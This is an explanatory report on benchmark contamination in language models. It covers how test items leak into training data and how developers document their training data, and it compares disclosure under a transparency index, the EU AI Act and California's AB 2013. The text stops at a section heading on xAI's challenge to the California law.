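# Pretraining data documentation and benchmark contamination in released language models: what is disclosed and what outsiders can verify

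## What does it mean for a benchmark to be contaminated?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes by picking one token after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers make these models in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability of each actual next token. In post-training, they adjust the weights further with smaller sets of instructions, human preferences and worked tasks to make the model act as an assistant.

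Much of the corpus comes from the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company trained and tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text that other models generated).

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of mathematics word problems. People use the score to estimate how well a model solves problems of that sort, since a model that solves most of the problems on the test will probably solve most similar ones. That inference fails if the training text included the test, because the model may be reproducing answers it could not have worked out. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through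 it and the other after looking at the answer key.

Evaluation designers in machine learning used to guard against contamination by fixing both a training set and a separate test set, which everyone generally used. As *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes, developers now choose their own training data and often keep them private, while other people write the tests and often publish them. Test writers therefore cannot see whether their test is in a private corpus. Even the corpus's owner may not know, because, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes, automated processes collect so much text that nobody can be sure what it contains. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), a position paper arguing for a remedy, calls it "nearly inevitable" that benchmark samples end up in corpora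 of this size. The phrase fits popular public benchmarks better than tests that have been kept private.

### Contamination, overlap and inflation

Contamination is a model's exposure during training to the items later used to test it, or to their answers. Train-test overlap is the share of a benchmark's items that match text in the training data under a stated rule. Score inflation is how much higher a model's score is than it would have been without contamination.

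The share of a benchmark that appears in the training corpus can differ widely from how much that overlap inflates the score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, 20 of which appear word for word in the corpus. The model answers all 20 correctly, plus 60 of the other 80, and scores 80%. If it would have solved 15 of the 20 without having seen them, the overlap is 20% but the inflation is only 5 points. An auditor with the corpus can count the 20 overlapping questions. Estimating the 15 is much harder, because it depends on how the model would have performed if trained without those questions, and nobody trained that version.

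Anthropic's correction to its system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same gap in a real evaluation. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, an improved detection method flagged 11 answers that the system had reached by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic only had to rerun 11 problems because the leaks occurred during the test. If the leaks had been in the training data, the equivalent check would have required training another model.

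Measured overlap also depends heavily on the matching rule. A common method is to search for n-grams, or runs of consecutive words, that appear in both the test item and the corpus. This method can miss reworded copies of an item, so a benchmark with no measured overlap may still be substantially contaminated.

### How test questions reach the training data

Suppose an invented benchmark includes this question: "A bakery sells rolls in bags of 6. Nadia buys 7 bags and gives away 15 rolls. How many rolls does she have left?" The answer is 27.

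The simplest way for a benchmark to enter training data is for its creators to upload the file to GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and datasets, and for a developer's web crawler to copy the page. Restricting access to the file offers only limited protection. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) points out that any user with access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face can upload it again in public, on purpose or by accident.

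If a benchmark question was adapted from a school workbook that was already online, the corpus could contain the workbook even if the benchmark file never leaked. Zhang and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a reading test whose held-out questions are based on public Wikipedia articles. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination, which they distinguish from direct contamination by asking whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would not have prevented it for a private genomics test built from published case reports.

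Benchmark questions also spread when people discuss them. A paper prints the bakery question as its sample item, someone works through it on a forum, and a homework site copies the solution. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how questions from medical exams spread across exam-preparation sites, forums, repositories and social platforms. The paper is about web search rather than training, but a crawler that gathers training text can reach many of the same pages.

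Testing a model can leak the test into later training data. For example, a researcher submits the bakery question to a company's chatbot, the company stores the conversation, and a later model trains on it. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed 255 papers from ChatGPT's first year and found 90 that had used its web interface, where OpenAI's terms allowed training on users' content. By their count, those papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. This count covers what OpenAI could have trained on, which may be far more than it did, and it assumes that researchers entered the whole dataset if their paper didn't mention sampling. It leaves out questions sent through the API, which lets other software call the model, because OpenAI's policy excluded those from training. Zhang and colleagues do list API use as a route to contamination,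 but whether it is one depends on the provider's terms and on whether the provider follows them.

Post-training sets can also contain benchmark material, even though they are much smaller than the pretraining corpus and developers assemble them more deliberately. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, verbatim in Olmo 3's data for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. The Olmo team reports results on ZebraLogic and had run a standard decontamination procedure, which searches for benchmark material to remove. It has since fixed the error. This evidence of exposure is about as firm as possible because anyone can look up the matching text, but it exists only because the Olmo team publishes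 its training data.

Synthetic data can also cause contamination, in a way that is harder to see. Suppose an older model trained on the bakery question, and a developer has that model write ten thousand practice problems. Some of them may be the bakery question with a name changed. A new model trained on these problems has then trained on a test item, even though its developer never used the benchmark file. Outsiders will find it hard to estimate how often this happens, and a developer's use of synthetic data is not by itself evidence of a leak.

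### The forms a leak can take

The bakery question could reach a model in any of these forms:

| Form | What the model is exposed to |
|---|---|
| Question only | The question exactly as the benchmark prints it, with no answer |
| Question with answer, verbatim | The same text, followed by "27" |
| Paraphrase | "Rolls come six to a bag. After buying seven bags, Nadia hands fifteen rolls to her neighbours. How many does she keep?" 27 |
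| Translation | « Une boulangerie vend des petits pains par sachets de 6. Nadia achète 7 sachets et donne 15 petits pains. Combien lui en reste-t-il ? » 27 |
| Same problem, different story | "A gardener plants 7 rows of 6 tulips, and deer eat 15. How many tulips survive?" 27 |
| Answer found during the test | Nothing in training; the model searches the web mid-test and opens a page with the question and "27" |

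Researchers disagree about whether a test question without its answer counts as contamination. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) includes it as "input contamination". *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as leakage that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test example. It therefore generally excludes questions without answers, though it acknowledges that they will probably raise performance anyway. The broader definition is safer for an auditor, because an answer missing from the page with the question may well be elsewhere in the corpus.

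Verbatim copies are the easiest to recognise. One GSM8K problem contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age", and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* suggests giving a model just "Jerica is" to see what follows. If the model supplies the rest exactly, the problem was very likely in its training data. If it doesn't, that is much weaker evidence that the problem was absent because, as Balloccu and colleagues observe, such checks catch only near-complete memorization, and training on a text can help a model even if the model cannot recite it.

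Paraphrases and translations of a test item change its wording but keep its meaning. Angulo and colleagues class them with verbatim copies because keeping the test secret would have prevented all of them. Training on text that has the same meaning as a test item but different wording is also called soft contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues define this category broadly, counting a training example as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. One of their real cases comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. The test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the Olmo 3 corpus contains a different function that does the same job. Quite possibly nobody copied the test item, since flattening a list is a common exercise.

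Under the taxonomy of Palavalli and colleagues, this is not contamination, because skill that a model picks up from related problems elsewhere counts as legitimate "prior task understanding." Angulo and colleagues would first look at what the score is supposed to show, which seems the right place to start. If the bakery benchmark is meant to show that a model can do school arithmetic, the tulip problems are simply practice for the test. But if it is meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, a corpus full of tulip problems undermines that claim, even though no test item leaked.

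The last row of the table uses "contamination" in a broader sense, because training plays no part in it. Han and colleagues named it search-time contamination. It affects agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search. Wang and colleagues grade it by severity. In the mildest case, the benchmark's own page merely appears in the agent's search results. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the bakery question or the passage it came from. In the most severe, that page also gives the answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent they studied most closely retrieved explicit answers for nearly a quarter of the questions they tested.

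An agent that retrieves an answer might have solved the question without it, since the questions that people copy most might also be the easy ones. Han and colleagues found that search agents from Perplexity reached Hugging Face copies, with answers, of about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. When they blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions from that and two other benchmarks, accuracy on them fell by roughly 15%, so the copies had raised the scores. Using a new benchmark does not prevent this, because an agent can find a test that went online yesterday. The evaluator has to check every run. For its own runs on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks sources known to discuss the benchmark, has a second model review the transcripts, and marks an answer wrong if the review confirms that it was retrieved.

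### Three claims and the access needed to check them

An auditor may want to check what was in the corpus, how the developer filtered it, or whether a particular score is clean. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Olmo 3 had public data and a documented filter, yet half of a test set got through the filter. A corpus full of test questions can still yield a clean score if the evaluator drops the exposed items before scoring. The final corpus contains only what the filter let through, so an outsider cannot see what it removed.

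Even the developer may not know whether contamination affected a score. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on 49 mathematics problems drawn from research abstracts of June 2026, the month the model's training data end. It reported that the data may have included some of those abstracts, that it had not verified this, and that it could not rule out some contamination. Angulo and colleagues want such reports to accept "unknown" as an entry, with a reason: nobody could check, the developer knows and will not tell, or nobody did check, as in Anthropic's case.

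How much an outsider can find out depends on their access to the model, and Ravaut and colleagues describe the three usual levels. With black-box access, an auditor sees only the model's text output. They can still give the model the first half of the bakery question and check whether it reproduces the second half. Gray-box access adds the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, so the auditor can also measure whether the original wording is suspiciously more probable than a fresh paraphrase. White-box access includes the weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model. The auditor can then study the model's workings more closely, but can't simply read the training text from the weights. At all three levels, the auditor is doing membership inference, which means estimating from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data.

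Full data access is separate from access to the model. An open-data model is released with a downloadable corpus as well as weights, so an auditor can search that corpus for the test question about Nadia and her rolls. If the post-training sets are also public, the search can establish whether the training data included a verbatim copy. It cannot establish how many points the copy added to the model's score, or whether an agent looked up the answer during the test. To check for a lookup, the auditor needs the log of that run.

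## What do developers publish about their training data?

Most models come without a training corpus that auditors can search, so readers depend on what the developer writes about the data. In 2018, researchers proposed two formats for this documentation, datasheets for datasets and model cards for models. The system cards that companies such as Anthropic publish today grew out of model cards.

### Datasheets and model cards

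In the electronics industry, even a simple capacitor comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data. Their datasheet is a set of questions for the dataset's creators to answer in prose, in seven groups:

- Motivation: why they made the dataset, who made it and who paid for it.
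- Composition: what each item is, how many items there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, what errors and duplicates remain, and whether any of it is confidential or personal.
- Collection process: how, when and by whom the data were gathered, and whether the people concerned knew and agreed.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling: what the creators removed or changed, whether they kept the raw data, and whether others can get the software they used.
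- Uses: what people have done with the dataset, and what they should not do with it.
- Distribution: who can obtain it, and under what license.
- Maintenance: who corrects errors and tells users about new versions.

An auditor looking for contamination would turn to the questions on composition, collection and preprocessing. A creator who had removed benchmark questions from a corpus could report this under preprocessing, where Gebru and colleagues give "removal of instances" as an example. But they don't ask whether a dataset contains test items from somebody else's benchmark. Their closest question is about recommended splits, meaning which part of the dataset to train on and which to hold back for testing. It rests on the assumption that the same people supply the training data and the test, which usually isn't true for language models.

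Gebru and colleagues also state that a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains. Readers who don't have the dataset can't check the datasheet's answers against it, so they have to rely on the creator's account.

The datasheet format suits small, purpose-built datasets best. One of the two sample datasheets in "Datasheets for Datasets" covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs built for deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Its creators could state that purpose in a few lines. A pretraining corpus serves no single task, and nobody has read it all. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, divided into documents of 1,000 tokens each, would contain 10 billion documents. A person reading one document a minute without sleeping would need about 19,000 years to finish.

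The developer of a large web corpus has to answer a datasheet's composition questions by reading a sample or running software over the whole corpus, so the answers are estimates with some error. This defeats part of the datasheet's purpose, because Gebru and colleagues wanted people to fill it in by hand and think about their choices while doing so. Some questions are also uninformative at this scale, since the creator of any large web corpus has to answer yes when asked whether the data might include anything offensive. Gebru and colleagues had already noted that people who scrape websites often have no way to ask for consent, and that data which change very frequently would need different questions.

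Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because face recognition systems and similar products worked worse for some groups of people than for others, and buyers had no way to find out. A model card is a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Ideally, the training data section would be as full as the evaluation data section, which names the datasets and explains why the developer chose them and how it processed them. But Mitchell and colleagues accepted that proprietary data or a non-disclosure agreement might prevent this, and in that case asked only for basic details, chiefly how different groups are represented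 in the data.

One of their two sample cards already uses this exception. The card, for a toxic comment classifier, describes the training data as proprietary, with comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. The other card, for a smile detector, lists the training split of a public set of celebrity photographs as the training data and its test split as the evaluation data. Those two lines give a reader nearly enough information to rule out contamination, but the card also mentions that the developers first pretrained the network for face recognition, and it doesn't name the data for that stage.

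People who adopt these formats tend to skip the parts an auditor needs. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the documentation of public datasets is most complete on uses and motivation and least complete on collection and processing, which are often not documented. Creators probably write what helps people use a dataset and leave out its history. Secrecy is an unlikely reason, since the data are public. For models, *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covered 32,000 model cards and found that, of the training sections developers had filled in, 32.7% discussed training data and 39.5% discussed settings such as batch size. The share of all cards that discuss training data would be lower, since these figures leave out cards with an empty training section.

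### What Anthropic discloses about Claude Fable 5.1

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic uses seven sentences to describe where the pretraining data came from and how it cleaned them, then adds a short paragraph on post-training and one line giving the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model has little or no information. Although Anthropic did not set out to write a datasheet, the datasheet questions are a reasonable measure of how much those lines cover.

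| Datasheet group | What Anthropic discloses | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Anthropic used the data to train these models | Why it chose this mix |
| Composition | Public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models | Total size, languages, the share of each source, the names of the datasets and of the models that wrote the synthetic text |
| Collection process | A crawler named ClaudeBot copies public pages, follows the robots.txt files in which site owners state what crawlers may copy, and stays away from pages behind a login; the knowledge cutoff is June 2026 | When collection began, and how Anthropic obtained the private datasets |
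| Preprocessing | Deduplication and classification, among other methods | What the classifiers look for, how much text they remove, and whether anyone outside can run the software |
| Uses | Training these models | Any other use of the same data |
| Distribution | The mix is proprietary | Whether any outsider has access |
| Maintenance | Nothing specific | How Anthropic corrects errors or updates the corpus |

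Four of the seven sentences concern the crawler, and they are mostly more useful to website owners than to auditors. Anthropic does not mention removing benchmark material here, although it discusses contamination of particular scores later in the card. Deduplication is not a substitute, because it may reduce forty copies of a test question to one, and the model still trains on that copy. The use of private datasets also limits what an auditor can learn by searching the web for a benchmark, since a question absent from every public page could still be in a dataset that Anthropic bought.

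The most useful item developers publish is the training data cutoff, because benchmark questions written from scratch in August 2026 are unlikely to be in pretraining data that end in June.

Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with a new system card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of that card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between its introductory training section and earlier ones. This suggests that the card's description of training data is reused text about how Anthropic generally gathers data, and is unlikely to show how one model's corpus differs from the last.

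### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

One card cannot show whether Anthropic is typical. The best source for comparing companies is an index that researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published since 2023. It covers foundation models, which are large models, including language models, that people adapt to many uses. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point and concerns something a company could disclose, such as the size of its training data. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release.

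The team asked 23 companies each for a report on its flagship model as of May 2025, and seven complied. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team compiled reports from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything the human readers had missed. The team did not score the other ten, which included Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, who declined to take part. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their results or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A high score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

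The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for the lowest score, at 14 each.

Much of the one-third fall in the average score over a year came from changes to the test and to the set of companies scored, rather than from companies becoming less transparent. In Wan and colleagues' revised test, 55 of the 100 indicators are new, only 9 are unchanged, and several are stricter. For instance, a company could once earn a point for broadly describing what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index and averaged 21.5, while the other nine averaged about 49.

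Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Stricter questions alone are unlikely to explain these drops, because IBM and Writer gained under the same questions. Mistral had also stopped filing its own report. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the research center behind the project.

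Training data was among the weakest areas in all three editions of the index. In 2025, twelve indicators covered how a company acquired its data: which public datasets, crawler and licensed sources it used, what it paid for licenses, what it took from its own users, what it paid people to write, and what other models generated. Companies earned an average of 31% of these points. Five more indicators covered the data's properties: its size, its mix of languages and subject areas, whether outsiders can access it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to rebuild the dataset. Companies averaged 15% on these, the lowest for any part of the index, and eight scored zero. The table gives the results for the 12 companies with language models.

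| Model | Weights downloadable | Points on data acquisition (of 12) | Points on data properties (of 5) | Discloses data size | Total score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 3.3 | Yes | 12 | 5 | Yes | 95 |
| Writer Palmyra X5 | No | 7 | 2 | Yes | 72 |
| AI21 Labs Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 11 | 0 | No | 66 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | No | 3 | 0 | No | 46 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | No | 4 | 0 | No | 41 |
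| Amazon Nova Premier | No | 2 | 0 | No | 39 |
| OpenAI o3 | No | 1 | 0 | No | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 2 | 1 | Yes | 32 |
| Meta Llama 4 | Yes | 4 | 1 | Yes | 31 |
| Alibaba Qwen 3 | Yes | 2 | 1 | Yes | 26 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | No | 0 | 0 | No | 18 |
| xAI Grok 3 | No | 0 | 0 | No | 14 |

The table records how each company behaved in spring 2025, when these were the flagship models. Anthropic has replaced Claude 4 several times since, but its entry would probably be much the same today, because the paragraph in its system cards has not changed.

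A company can earn full marks on data without giving outsiders enough to check for contamination. For the acquisition indicators, it has to list only the five largest sources of each kind. A benchmark of a thousand short questions would never appear on such a list, because it is a minute fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens. A company earns the point for outside access if some third party has direct access to the data, even if the public cannot download it. It can also generally earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. One indicator in the index directly covers contamination, by checking whether the company measures and publishes train-test overlap. No company, including IBM, earned that point.

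### Open weights without open data

The five companies that let anyone download their flagship model's weights scored about 50 on average, compared with about 35 for the eight that did not. That lead is entirely due to IBM and AI21 Labs. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are far better known, all finished in the bottom half. Each earned only one point for data properties, for stating how much data it used.

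Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Downloadable weights are therefore a poor guide to whether a developer has described its training data.

Most models with public training data come from outside the large companies. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Olmo 3 comes from a nonprofit, the Allen Institute for AI. Wan and colleagues exclude nonprofit and academic developers from their index, so its averages cover only companies and omit some of the most open developers.

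Olmo 3 also shows why documentation cannot replace the data. Its developers could have truthfully described their decontamination procedure in a datasheet, but without the files, outsiders would not have learned that the procedure had missed the ZebraLogic puzzles.

### Why developers keep their data secret

Copyright is probably the strongest motive for secrecy. Wan and colleagues note that ongoing suits against several developers discourage openness about training data, and that Anthropic settled one such suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources would show other rights holders whether they had a claim, which is why writers and publishers want one. The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that sell there to publish a summary of their training data.

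Legal caution about data predates these lawsuits. When Gebru and colleagues tested early datasheets with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with questions about the underlying facts. The researchers warned that a datasheet could still expose its publisher to legal risk or reveal proprietary information.

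Competition is the other motive for secrecy. Choosing and cleaning data is expensive, and a rival who knew how a developer did it could skip much of the work. IBM is the usual counterexample, since it earned every available point on data and computing power and still sells its models. Wan and colleagues take the wide spread of scores as evidence that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. But IBM had less to lose than some developers. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. A company that has spent far more on a leading model would help its rivals more by disclosing its methods.

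IBM also has more to gain from disclosure. Its customers are businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a product on somebody else's model, and its advertising contrasts Granite with models trained on pirated data. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Surprisingly, one company that declined to take part told Wan and colleagues that this sort of transparency is not appropriate for a company focused on business customers. Another said that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and a third that its team was too busy.

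Privacy is a good reason not to publish a whole corpus, because web text contains names, addresses and medical histories, and some developers also train on their users' conversations. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a token count or a list of languages, which don't identify anyone. Secrecy also does little for the users whose data are in the corpus. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, do not explain whether a request to delete personal data also removes that data from the training corpus.

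Developers also worry about misuse, since details of how a model works might help someone copy or attack it. Anthropic and Google have both cited security as a reason for withholding information on some of the index's indicators. Yet both earned the point for describing how they protect their weights from theft, which one might expect them to be especially guarded about. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosing the level of detail they ask for on that topic does little or no harm to security. The security argument for withholding the size of a corpus seems even weaker.

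None of these motives is a strong reason to withhold train-test overlap. A developer can search its own corpus and publish the figure without naming a source, describing a filter or exposing anyone's personal data. However, the search takes some work, and the result may be embarrassing. Wan and colleagues observe that companies publish benchmark scores partly because good scores help sell the model. Low overlap would make those scores more convincing, but the developer can't know the result before searching, and high overlap would give buyers a reason to discount the scores.

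## What does the law require developers to disclose?

Two laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013, require developers to publish information about their training data. Legislators wrote both mainly for consumers and for people who want to know whether a company trained on their work or personal details. Neither law requires developers to report train-test overlap. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the aims of such laws with what companies must disclose, and found that no legislation on generative AI yet aimed to prevent overlap. The closest rule they found is in the AI Act, which requires training data for high-risk systems, such as those in health care or criminal justice, to be as free of errors as possible. That rule would cover contamination only if regulators counted a leaked test question as an error.

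### The European summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The requirement also applies to developers of open-weight models.

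Developers have to use a template that the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued in July 2025. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers both pretraining and post-training. It excludes text that a model retrieves while answering, so it doesn't cover search-time contamination.

| Part of the template | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
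| Model | Name and version, date of release in the EU, and any existing model that it modified |
| Types and amounts of data | Whether the data include text, images, audio or video; a size band and general description for each; the languages; the month in which collection last took place |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset and a link to it; a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether it signed licenses with rights holders, and for which types of data |
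| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones, if the public already knows of them; otherwise a general description |
| Crawled web data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behavior; the collection period; the kinds of site; a list of the top domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated the data, if they are on the market; information about any others |
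| Other sources | A description of, for example, scanned documents or the work of human labelers |
| Processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content |

For text, the size bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so a corpus of 2 billion tokens and one of 9 trillion fall in the same band. The Commission chose broad bands to protect trade secrets. Open Future, a group that had proposed a fuller template, objected to them in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, saying it had asked for precise figures.

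A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. A developer that used 5 trillion tokens of public text datasets would therefore have to name only those with more than 150 billion tokens. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each has only 100,000 tokens, so even a developer that knowingly trained on the benchmark file could describe it in general terms without naming it.

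For crawled data, the developer must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A domain is a whole site, such as github.com, which hosts many benchmarks alongside a vast amount of ordinary code. The Commission did not require a list of individual works because it considered that more than the "summary" the Act calls for. It recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list.

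The synthetic data field is more useful to an auditor. If an older model on the market generated some of the training text, the developer must name that model and link to its summary, if one exists. An auditor who suspects that the older model's output contained test questions then knows which model to examine.

Decontamination would fit most naturally under processing, but the Commission limited that part to copyright and illegal content. It expressly excluded data selection, such as choosing data to make a model more capable. A developer that removed benchmark questions from its corpus can mention this in an optional comment box.

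The Act separately requires developers to write technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They don't have to publish it. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include where the training data came from and how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered it. A developer might therefore describe its decontamination, but the annex doesn't require a measure of benchmark overlap either.

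### How many developers have complied?

Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published one.

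The number of summaries rose as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 by early December. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could find none. They include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, and also IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2, even though IBM holds the record score on the voluntary transparency index. The lab calls this part of the list preliminary. Some of the missing summaries may exist, since the lab says it found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral only by accident.

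The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness, using 242 measures. The best grades went mostly to small or public projects, such as the French company Pleias and Switzerland's Apertus. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+. The grades mostly measure how well a summary serves people with legal rights in the data, and they cannot establish that a developer's answers are true.

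Some of the gaps that the lab described in August also make contamination harder to check. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), it reported that no developer had listed the domains it crawled, despite the explicit rule. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated versions they had used. An auditor could search a given version for a test question, but without the date would not know which one to search. Some of the wording was also ambiguous. Anthropic, for instance, stated that "some data" was collected up to a given date, which leaves open whether other data was collected later.

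### Enforcement by the AI Office

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received questions about how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published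 the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security and outside evaluators' access. A Commission spokesman described the questions as mostly about safety and copyright in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and neither he nor Virkkunen mentioned benchmarks.

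The requests are preliminary and may not lead to formal investigations. They will probably produce more summaries, and perhaps the missing domain lists. They are less likely to show whether the summaries are accurate, because the AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether particular works were in the corpus.

### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their own websites. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the 12 required topics. Developers must name the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how the data serve the system's purpose, and give the kinds of data and the number of data points,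 for which ranges will do. They must also state whether:

- the datasets contain copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- they bought or licensed the datasets
- the datasets include personal information
- the datasets include aggregate consumer information
- they cleaned or processed the data, and why
- they used synthetic data.

The remaining topics are when they collected the data, including whether collection continues, and when they first used them.

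The question about cleaning is the closest either law comes to addressing contamination. A developer that removed benchmark questions to keep its scores valid could say so here. Shen and colleagues treat a description of data processing as the minimum disclosure for any assurance that training data and benchmarks do not overlap. But a developer could also truthfully answer only that it removed duplicates and low-quality text.

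According to Shen and colleagues, legislators weakened the bill's wording from "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" after industry groups raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility. There is no template, so the published statements vary. OpenAI briefly lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini, in one brief statement, but acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's statement is the most detailed of the three and attempts to address every required topic. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the statements is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

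Penalties are also low by European standards. AB 2013 does not name an enforcement agency, so the state would probably use its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer might rationally risk those penalties, since full disclosure could help someone bring a much more expensive copyright or privacy suit.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

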